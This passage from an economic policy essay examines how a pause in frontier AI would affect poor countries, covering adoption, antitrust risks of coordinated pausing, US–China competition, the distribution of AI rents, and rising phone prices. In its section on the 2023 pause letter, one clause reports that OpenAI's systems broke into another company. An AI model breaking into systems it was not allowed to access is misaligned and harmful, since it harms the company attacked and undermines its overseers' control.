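Adoption figures give a rough idea of how long poorer countries might take to adopt existing AI. In April 2025, ChatGPT had reached nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The table shows how long after December 2026 each group would take to reach 25%, if its share has grown at a steady rate since April 2025 and continues to.

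| Country group | Share grows 50% a year | Share doubles every year | Share triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Lower-middle-income | 2.5 years | 9 months | Already there |
| Upper-middle-income | 1.9 years | 5 months | Already there |

These times are probably too short for most uses. Even rich countries had not exhausted the benefits of AI by April 2025, and trying a chatbot offers much less than having an AI tutor at school or an AI adviser at work. The figures also leave out people who are offline. A pause that began now would still leave available models much more capable than those in these trials, so a school that had got everything it could out of GPT-4 would have nearly four years of later improvements to adopt.

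For some uses, poor countries may have nothing to gain from existing AI. If no existing model can safely run a clinic without a trained clinician, or give a struggling shopkeeper advice that helps more than it harms, wider adoption will not provide those benefits. People who need them start to lose out as soon as a pause delays the first model that could provide them.

For everyday uses such as tutoring, information and forecasts, low-income countries would probably still have plenty to adopt during a pause of about three years, provided existing models stayed available and kept getting cheaper. Middle-income countries have less protection because their leading firms already use AI agents and could miss better ones within a year or two. A ten-year pause would probably outlast the new gains from existing models in most countries outside the poorest group, and for many uses in the poorest countries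 too. These timings are judgements about when losses would begin. Even a shorter pause would delay whatever came after the existing models.

Better evidence could narrow the range. Repeated surveys in low-income countries would show which column of the adoption table is closest to actual use, especially if they asked how people use AI and included those who share a phone. Researchers could also track the price of having AI do the same task over time, such as answering a teacher's question correctly in Krio, and estimate how much of the price drop comes from new frontier models rather than from cheaper chips and distillation.

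The most useful missing evidence would come from a trial that gives some classrooms an old model and others the newest one, with the same teacher training and lessons. If pupils learned equally well with both, a pause would do them little harm for years. The uncertainty in the Sierra Leonean result suggests that such a trial would need about 500 classrooms to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two models, roughly ten times as many as Google and Fab AI had.

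## Does a pause protect the firms and states already ahead?

The existing models that poor countries would depend on during a pause come mostly from a few companies in the United States and China. Critics fear that a pause would make those companies' lead permanent. Some versions of a pause would do that, but others would help rivals catch up.

### Who is ahead

Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, none of them low-income, had data centres specialised for AI. Computing power is even more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI identified AI supercomputers containing a minority of the world's AI chips, and estimated that year that the United States hosted about three-quarters of their capacity and China about 15%.

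The American lead in chipmaking may be growing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic cites the analysis to argue that democracies should defend their lead, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including some smuggled in and some rented in foreign data centres. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one.

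Few companies build frontier models. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs". He saw no concentration problem, because their models keep overtaking one another in tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five rivals may be enough to keep prices down. But *America First*, an essay on pacing, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and that Chinese companies are some months behind. If so, Malawi's government can choose among several companies but depends on one foreign government's export rules.

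### How a lead could become permanent

A pause could leave the leaders with models that nobody else is allowed to build. Under the draft treaty's training cap, a company that already owned a model above the cap could keep selling it, while a newcomer in Bangalore or Lagos could not legally train one to match it. The newcomer could still adapt an open-weight model from before the cap, so the leaders would be best protected where their closed models were much better than the open ones.

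Licences and audits also burden small companies more, because much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) warns that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments can exempt small developers, but if the exemption does not cover models near the frontier, developers will lose it just as they become able to compete with the leaders.

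An agreement to slow down could save the leading companies a lot of money. Suppose four companies share a $200 billion market equally, and each spends $20 billion a year on its next model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the others. If all four skip a year, each keeps its quarter of the market and together they save $80 billion, while their customers use the old models for a year longer. A sincere safety pause would look much like a cartel from outside, since both require rivals to hold back a better product together. EconoTimes adds that a pause would give companies time to recover what they spent on their existing models. A pause could also be an excuse if progress was stalling anyway.

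During a pause, the leaders would keep their customers, the data those customers generate, and their access to capital. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A follower with few customers would still have to pay for staff and chips. But customers have less reason to stay with a leader whose product has stopped improving, particularly if cheaper rivals may continue to improve theirs. A pause might also shrink the whole market, so a leader could gain ground on its rivals and still lose money for its shareholders.

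### When competitors agree to slow down

Antitrust law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* sets out the problem (Felstead, 2026). American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. The classic example is an agreement to limit output. A coordinated pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

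Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
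|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Probably not, since a company that stops alone loses ground |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium | More likely |
| The companies sign a binding agreement with one another | High | Most likely |

The features that would make a pause hold, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but few companies would want to spend years in court and risk triple damages to find out.

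On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei published his pacing plan, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes statements of support that the heads of the other companies made publicly on the day Amodei published the plan. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, so a subscriber in Nairobi who lost the same value would get nothing if they won.

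Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. According to Just Security, regulators had already made the law less clear by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and their advice on individual cases often takes months. But the request for help aroused suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

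At the end of September, technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. A day later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC would investigate AI companies.

Felstead's preferred remedy is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He thinks such a law is unlikely soon. It would remove the danger of a private cartel, but a pause could still protect leaders in other ways. For example, Congress could let existing companies keep their best models while shutting out everyone else.

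### Trump and Beijing disagree about who would gain

Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

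The next day, September 13, President Donald Trump objected that a slowdown would endanger the American lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but worried about losing the country's edge. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted a slowdown.

China objected for the opposite reason. A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry saw the essay as more proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan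 a Cold War script*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

Trump expected a slowdown to shrink the American lead because he pictured the United States slowing down while China did not. Beijing expected Amodei's version to preserve or enlarge that lead, since it would limit Chinese access to chips whether or not China agreed to anything.

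### Which designs close the gap

Suppose a leader is six months of progress ahead of a follower, where one month of progress is what either gains in a month at full speed. The numbers are invented, and real progress is less steady. The table shows how the two cases differ over one year.

| Design | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
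| Leader alone slows to half speed | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Same, but half the follower's progress depends on the leader's | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both slow to half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both slow to half speed, and chip controls halve the follower's speed again | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| All new training stops | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the leader has a licence to train, at half speed | 6 | 0 | 12 |

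Trump's prediction comes true if the United States slows down alone and China can keep going without it. Most people who want a pause don't propose that the United States act alone. Pause AI, one of the more radical campaign groups, asks for a treaty that China would also sign. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee whose warnings helped start the September debate, likewise called for "mutual slowing". Ordinary safety rules would slow American companies far less than a pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of such rules at perhaps 1–2%, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

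Even a slowdown by the United States alone might not let China overtake it. *America First* suggests that Chinese companies may depend so heavily on American models that they would slow down too. They can imitate those models through distillation, for example. If the leader moves at a share s of full speed, and a share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the lead shrinks each month by

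*(1 − s) × (1 − d)*

months of progress. With the leader at half speed, a six-month lead lasts one year if d is zero, two years if d is 0.5 and ten years if d is 0.9. Copying also becomes useless once the follower has drawn level, so it cannot explain how China would take the lead.

Nobody has measured d, the share of each new foreign model that derives from American ones. *America First* calls its own argument speculation and proposes that researchers estimate this share. It is unlikely to be close to 1, because Chinese companies have invented techniques that American ones now use. American companies may also be using Chinese work to stay ahead, in which case they would lose something if China slowed down.

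A fixed ceiling gives the follower its best chance of catching up, as long as the ceiling is at or above the leader's level. The leader stops at the ceiling, and the follower catches up some months later, or later still if it lacks chips. If the ceiling applies only to what companies release, the leader can keep improving its models in private and release a much better one when the pause ends. A ceiling well below the leader's level, like the one in the draft treaty, works like a freeze.

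Even an equal limit on speed makes a lead last longer. If both sides move at half speed, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level, and its customers have a worse product for twice as long. This fits Amodei's claim that pacing would not erase American companies' advantage. If chip controls slow the follower further, the lead grows, as Beijing complained. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

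The same table applies to companies within one country. When one company pauses alone, its competitors can overtake it. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", as Felstead notes. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore protects its position much less than an industry-wide limit would.

### Is the call to slow down regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, accuses Anthropic of using the Chinese threat to justify rules that would restrict open models, harm startups and universities, and entrench its own position. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics of a slowdown fear it would consolidate the power of frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up.

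Karpf thinks Amodei may well be sincere and agrees that commercial racing is dangerous. He objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's own company is winning. On this view, the remedy is public control of the slowdown rather than faster development.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when critics accused it of regulatory capture. Anthropic's early commitment to outside evaluators is some evidence of sincerity, though hosting them costs little for a company of its size. The delay to its next model is better evidence, because the company may lose ground to its rivals.

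Companies can also profit from racing, so their interests are a poor guide to whether a pause is wise. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen used the risk of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has benefited from this narrative. Anyone who treats support for a slowdown as proof of capture because it benefits the leaders would have to treat opposition from companies that want fewer rules the same way.

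The details of a pause proposal are a better guide to whether it protects the leaders than the motives of its supporters. Leaders have most to gain if they help decide who gets a licence and when the pause ends. They have least to gain if an independent body decides both, small developers get help paying for audits, and anyone may catch up to the ceiling. Amodei's plan leaves most of these points open, so the charge of capture is still hard to confirm or dismiss.

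### What became of a warning from 2023

In the debate after the 2023 letter, some opponents argued that a pause would concentrate power when it ended. Most proposals restricted the training of models but let chipmakers continue. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, so at that rate a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If a government lifted the pause all at once, one or a few companies could use the extra computing power to get far ahead.

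A longer pause would produce a larger leap. At the same rate, a two-year pause would leave developers with about 1.7 times as much computing power per dollar, and a six-month pause with 1.15 times. Companies would also own more chips by then, so their total computing power would rise by more. Ending the pause in stages would spread out the increase, although the opponents doubted that politicians would manage this.

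Opponents of a pause also predicted that it would cover only some countries, and that researchers and companies would move to places with weaker rules. Safety researchers would be limited to studying GPT-4, which the opponents thought developers could already control fairly well.

No laboratory paused, so neither prediction has been properly tested. But China came within months of the frontier anyway, which makes the risk of a pause in only some countries more serious than it was in 2023. The opponents' confidence about safety now looks less justified, because OpenAI's systems have broken into another company, though Amodei shares their view that safety researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023.

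Newer proposals deal with some of these objections. The draft treaty would track chips and require both the United States and China to take part, while Amodei's plan lets training continue at a slower rate, so less unused computing power would build up. But if AI helps to build better AI, whoever has the most capable models and the most chips at the end of a pause could accelerate fastest, and that is unlikely to be a company in a poor country.

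### What a frozen lead means for everyone else

Malawi has no realistic chance of building a frontier model, so it would not lose one if a pause froze the positions of the United States and China. India and Brazil could lose something. Suppose such a country would otherwise have a 5% chance of building a frontier company in the years a pause would cover, and success would raise its income by 2%. A ban on new entrants would then cost it 0.1% of its income on average. That loss is small, and the 5% chance may be too generous, but a government may also value independence from foreign suppliers for reasons other than income.

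For countries that only buy AI, competition between the leaders matters more than which of them is ahead. Suppose a service costs $2 a month to provide. The most each person would pay for it is spread evenly between $0 and $20 a month in a rich country, and between $0 and $4 in a poor country.

| Market | Price in the poor country | People served there | People served in the rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
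| One seller, same price everywhere | $11 | None | 45% |
| One seller, separate prices | $3 | 25% | 45% |
| Many sellers | $2 | 50% | 90% |

A single seller that charges the same price everywhere sets it for rich customers and ignores poor ones, unless there are vastly more poor ones. Setting a separate price for each country helps, but competition helps twice as many people in the poor country. Competition from China therefore matters to people in Malawi, because Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones, and many are open-weight.

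A ceiling at today's frontier would let Chinese developers catch up, which could benefit users in poor countries by giving them a better substitute for American models and giving American companies more reason to cut their prices. Equal limits on the speed of development would leave Chinese models as far behind as they are now. Chip controls that slowed China further would have the opposite effect to a ceiling. These effects depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, and they might stop once they no longer needed to do so to win customers. Criminals could also use better open models, and poor countries have few defences against cyberattacks.

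The difference between the designs matters less for services that poor countries can already get cheaply. A teacher who asks a chatbot a few questions a month doesn't need a frontier model, or a second company supplying one. The difference matters more for AI agents, which use far more computing power and may require frontier models.

An agreement between the United States and China could also let the two governments decide when anyone else may train a frontier model. Countries without such a model would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly fixed the list of recognised nuclear powers, though it at least promised the other members something in return.

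## Does racing concentrate the gains of AI even more?

A race could entrench the leaders more firmly than a pause would, if it lets them claim most of the income from AI before anyone else owns a share. AI rents are the income that goes to the owners of models, chips and data centres rather than to workers or users. People who fear a race expect these rents to grow much faster than wages, and companies in the United States and China own most of the assets that will earn them.

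### Equal wages, unequal incomes

A simple trade model published in 2026 separates the effect of AI on wages from the effect of owning AI. It divides the world into a rich North and a poor South, and workers into skilled (those with a formal education) and unskilled. The North is richer only because more of its workers are skilled. The model uses Heckscher–Ohlin trade theory, in which countries export goods that rely heavily on the resources they have most of. Bangladesh, where most workers have little formal education, exports T-shirts, while Taiwan exports microchips. Because these goods sell at the same price everywhere, trade evens out wages for the same type of work across countries.

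In the model, AI is a growing supply of skilled labour. As it takes over more skilled work, skilled workers' pay falls, while unskilled workers' pay rises because they have more skilled labour to work alongside. This brings wages in rich countries (the North) and poor countries (the South) closer together, contrary to what most people would expect. In the extreme case, education adds nothing to a person's wage, so average wages in the North and South are equal.

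The rents reverse this result. The model assumes that the North owns 80% of AI rents and the South 20%. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for a world where 20 people live in the North, 80 live in the South, and AI doubles the world's income.

| Income per head | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage before AI | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Wage after AI | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1 |
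| AI rent | $48,000 | $3,000 | 16 |
| Total after AI | $60,000 | $15,000 | 4 |

Southerners end up 50% richer than before, but the gap between North and South doubles. The published model shows the same pattern. The South grows richer in absolute terms, but inequality rises unless the South owns around two-thirds of the world's AI rents. The threshold is that high because most people live in the South, so its share of the rents is divided among many more people. The South actually owns a low single-digit share of AI capital, so even the 20% in the model is too high.

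The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the starting point, though. If G is the ratio of incomes before AI, w the common wage afterwards and r the average AI rent per head, the South needs a share of

*(5r + w − Gw) / (5r + 1.25Gr)*

to keep the ratio where it was. This formula belongs to the example above, not to the published model, but it shows how much the threshold can move.

| Income ratio before AI | Share the South needs if rents are half of all income | Share it needs if rents are nearly all income |
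|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 73% |
| 2 | 53% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A wider initial gap lowers the threshold because equal wages then do more to close it. But wages would not become equal in practice. Economists attribute only about half of the income differences between countries to skills, and AI that replaces skilled workers would leave the other half in place, which would push the threshold back up. Whatever numbers are used, ownership matters more as rents make up more of the world's income.

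The model could also be wrong about which workers AI replaces. If AI makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, their pay rises, and the North gains from wages as well as rents. If AI-driven robots replace unskilled workers, the South loses the wages that make up most of its income.

### The loss of export manufacturing

Many developing countries escaped poverty by selling goods made by unskilled workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI may close this route. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was growing rice. It built factories instead, starting with cheap goods that needed a lot of labour and moving on to more complex ones. Exports brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and knowledge. If machines can do the work as cheaply,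 companies have less reason to build that first factory in a poor country.

Their argument rests on a model in which the world makes goods from machines (K) and labour (L):

*Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)*

Workers receive a share 1 − α of income, and machine owners receive the rest. Automation raises α, which increases total output but shifts income from workers to machine owners. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how many machines there already are. With two units of machines per worker, a rise in α from 0.3 to 0.4 increases world output by 7% and cuts wages by 8%. A country that owns few machines and earns most of its income from labour then becomes poorer in absolute terms, even though the world becomes richer. A government could tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but it cannot tax winners who live abroad.

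Higher returns encourage investors to build more machines, which makes workers more productive again. If investors keep building until the return falls back to its old level, the stock of machines in the example grows by about four-fifths, and wages end up 17% higher than before automation. Workers lose out in the years before that happens, so the speed of change matters. Korinek and Stiglitz note that slow technological change leaves time to adjust, although they also describe cases in which workers never recover, for example because scarce land or natural resources absorb the gains.

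This supports a gradual rollout more than a halt. During a halt, investors have little reason to build machines for a technology they cannot use yet. If the halt ends and the technology arrives all at once, the same fall in wages follows a few years later.

Services may not replace the lost factories. In United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, says the usual steps of development are disappearing: cheap labour, then manufactured exports, then call centres and data entry. Call centres and data entry gave India, the Philippines and Kenya their early service exports, and they are also the work language models do most easily. Marwala is more certain than the evidence allows, since studies disagree about whether AI has reduced outsourcing so far. Korinek and Stiglitz see more hope in farming, health care and tourism, where machines are further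 from replacing people.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Rents and lost exports would leave poor countries behind, but they would still be part of one world economy. Davidson considers a more extreme outcome in a self-described speculative essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). A country that led in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

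When countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks AI able to do all cognitive and physical work could end this, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

after t years, where k sets the pace. Take a leader with 60% of world output and an initial growth rate of 6%, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 4%. The leader's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. The formula then breaks down, since it implies infinite growth before year 17, but the leader could be far ahead before physical limits slowed it.

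The argument works only for a country or bloc that produces more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson finds it plausible that AI would raise the American share above half, given that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

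The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is how Japan and China caught up so fast. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad, and would lose income by doing so. Davidson expects that, by default, American AI companies would instead compete to sell advice abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might keep most of the gain if it could choose among several AI suppliers, but a single supplier could take most of it.

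A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research themselves, because few humans would know any secrets to leak. On this view, a head start of some years, or perhaps only months, would be enough.

Current American policy pushes toward both concentrating and spreading the gains of AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which split the world into rich and poor economies, and described how the administration was preparing for "American AI dominance". The administration wants to achieve this partly by exporting American technology, which would spread both the technology and dependence on it. Limits on chip sales to China, by contrast, restrict access to American technology.

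A race between companies affects a country like Kenya differently from a race between states. Companies racing for customers have a reason to sell to Kenyans cheaply, while states racing for power have a reason to decide who may buy. Both races are happening at once, and most warnings about "racing" don't distinguish between them.

### What UN experts have found

The most prominent warning of a growing gap is *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP). It reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. The title refers to the 19th century, which began with almost no income gap between world regions and ended with the industrial powers far ahead.

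UNDP describes two gaps that reinforce each other. The first is in the capability to use AI. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article about the report, states that in Asia and the Pacific, the region UNDP studied most closely, about a quarter of people are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. The second gap is in vulnerability. For example, women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation. Countries with weak, coal- or oil-based power systems may also end up hosting data centres for the rest of the world, bearing the pollution but getting little of the profit. This fits the trade model, since a host country earns rent on land and payments for electricity, and neither rises much when AI becomes more valuable.

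UNDP does not expect poor countries to lose outright. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and warns about AI that governments leave unmanaged. Most of its evidence is about problems such as low internet use and weak skills, which would leave a country behind whether AI improved quickly or slowly, though a fast pace gives it less time to catch up. Only UNDP's *Silicon states*, a short earlier brief, names an "AI arms race" as a danger in itself, because governments that build up their own AI as a strategic asset have less reason to share it.

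A second warning came in July 2026 from 40 scientists whom the UN had asked for a regular assessment of AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) traces concentration through the whole supply chain:

| Stage | Who dominates |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, with at least 80% of the market |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with at least 80% |
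| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, with at least 80% |
| Fast memory, cloud computing, paid access to models | Three largest suppliers at each stage, with more than 60% |
| Notable new models in 2025 | United States 59, China 35, all other countries 13 |

The panel thinks suppliers with this much power can charge high rents, which even firms outside the AI industry have to pay. It also notes that AI has unusually large economies of scale, because only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most powerful systems. This is one way racing itself could concentrate the gains. If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, developing new generations faster drives out poorer companies and countries sooner.

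In one forecast that the panel cites, full automation raises world output about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. How the gains are shared would then depend almost entirely on who owns the machines. Other forecasts in the same report put the productivity gain below 1% over ten years, which would leave few new rents to divide.

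The panel admits that most economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and even there the effects vary. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other jobs, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If institutions make that much difference between two rich countries, the effect in Bangladesh is very uncertain.

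### More expensive phones

The AI build-out already raises the price of phones for poor buyers. Phones and data centres both need memory chips, and AI companies can pay more for them. According to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a forecast by the market research firm IDC, long-term supply agreements and fixed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. Memory is a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, so makers of cheap phones have the least room to absorb higher memory prices.

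IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Phones below $100 were already disappearing by August 2026, according to *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction* (Keverenge, 2026).

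| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| All smartphones shipped | about 1,267 million | 953 million |
| Below $200 | 533 million | about 180 million |
| $200 or more | about 734 million | about 773 million |

Some phones will leave the under-$200 group only because their price rises from, say, $190 to $220. This probably explains only a small part of the change in the table, where shipments below $200 fall by about 353 million and those above it rise by about 39 million. Many people will keep an old phone for longer or buy a used one, so a lost sale does not always leave someone without a phone, but the loss is greatest for people who have never owned one.

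Phone makers may raise prices by 10–30%, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). A 30% increase would add $45 to the price of a $150 phone. That is slightly more than the $40 or so that a one-year delay in AI would cost someone living on $1,000 a year, in the IMF's high-adoption forecast for sub-Saharan Africa. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first applies only to people who buy a phone and the second is an average. But buyers would pay the higher price now, while the benefits of AI in that forecast build up over ten years. Higher phone prices would also delay those benefits, since most people in poor countries would use AI on a phone.

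A pause would not necessarily make phones cheap again. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC sees no rebound in computer sales even if demand for AI cools. Companies have already signed contracts for years of memory and would still need it to run existing models. A halt in training would free up memory soon only if it led companies to cancel data centres.

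### How a race could spread the gains

The trade model assumes that owners of AI can charge much more than it costs to run, but competition could change that. If many companies sell an unlimited supply of artificial skilled labour, its price falls towards the cost of electricity and hardware. The rents disappear, and the gain goes to users. For example, a clinic might be willing to pay $10 a month for an AI service that costs $1 to run. It gains $1 a month if a monopolist charges $9, and $9 if competition brings the price down to $1. With competition, a poor country doesn't need to own any AI companies to benefit from them.

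AI prices have fallen quickly during the race. The cost of an AI answer for teachers in Sierra Leone dropped by about 99% between early 2022 and 2024. Competition among five companies limits what each can charge for its older models.

Open-weight models further limit developers' rents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that a country using one can keep sensitive data within its borders, and that the developer cannot withdraw access. But users still need chips to run the model. If competition removes the profit from models while Nvidia and TSMC keep their market positions, part of the rent will go to the chipmakers instead of benefiting users such as clinics.

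AI may also narrow differences in pay. Several experiments found that it helps less skilled workers more than skilled ones at the same task. The panel accepts this evidence but warns that gaps between firms, regions and countries could still widen. An inexperienced clerk in Lagos may catch up with a more experienced colleague, while both fall behind workers in London who have better tools. In the Kenyan trial of AI business advice, the owners who were already struggling did worse with it.

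These arguments weaken the claim that racing must concentrate the gains, but only while companies compete closely enough to keep prices down. Users lose that protection if one company pulls far enough ahead to raise its prices, or if a government restricts what its companies may sell. Nobody knows how likely that is. Several companies and two countries have stayed close together for years, which is the main evidence that close competition will last. The main reason to doubt it is that there are few suppliers further up the supply chain.

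### Would a pause spread them instead?

Even if racing does concentrate the gains of AI, a pause might not spread them, because the same owners might collect the same rents a few years later. Suppose the rise in incomes shown in the table of Northern and Southern incomes would come in 2030 without a pause and in 2033 with one. For those three years, the pause would keep the North's income at twice the South's instead of four times, but it would also keep Southerners on $10,000 a year instead of $15,000. From 2033, the North would earn four times as much as the South, as it would have without the pause.

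A pause makes a lasting difference only if something changes during it that would not have changed otherwise, and the obvious candidate is ownership. If the South's share of the rents rose by one percentage point a year, it would be 23% in 2033 and the ratio of incomes would be 3.8 instead of 4. But the pause helps only if it makes ownership easier to get, because if the South would have bought those shares anyway, the ratio in 2033 would be 3.8 without a pause too.

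A pause might spread ownership of AI more widely in two ways. First, shares in AI companies could become cheaper, as in Bayesian Investor's model of a two-year halt. Poorer countries' pension funds and governments could then buy more with the same money, if they had any to spare and were willing to take the risk. Second, a pause would stop the current owners from using new rents to buy more chips and data centres. In a race, a company that earns an extra $10 billion from one generation of models can spend it on the next, so an early lead in ownership grows. A two-year pause would help latecomers only if they kept investing during it.

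Latecomers would need to buy stakes in chip or model companies to capture much of the economic rents from AI, because leasing land to a foreign data centre brings in little of them. Governments could instead claim a share through taxes or through agreements with the countries that lead in AI. Korinek and Stiglitz want global tax rules that let countries tax digital sales within their borders, because a government in Dhaka acting alone has little power to tax a company in California. Such rules take years to negotiate, and a pause could provide that time. It could also remove the urgency, since there would be fewer new rents to tax.

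More competition would reduce the rents that anyone has to share. Increasing competition would mean keeping open-weight models legal, letting followers catch up to the frontier, and building more capacity at the stages where one supplier has most of the market. *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, by Korinek and Stiglitz for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, also suggests giving developing countries free or cheap use of patented technology. This would cost inventors little because they earn most of their licence income in rich countries. Some pause rules would work against these measures. United Nations University warns that firms in developing countries may be unable to afford to prove that they comply with strict safety rules, which would shut them out of major markets even if their products were safe.

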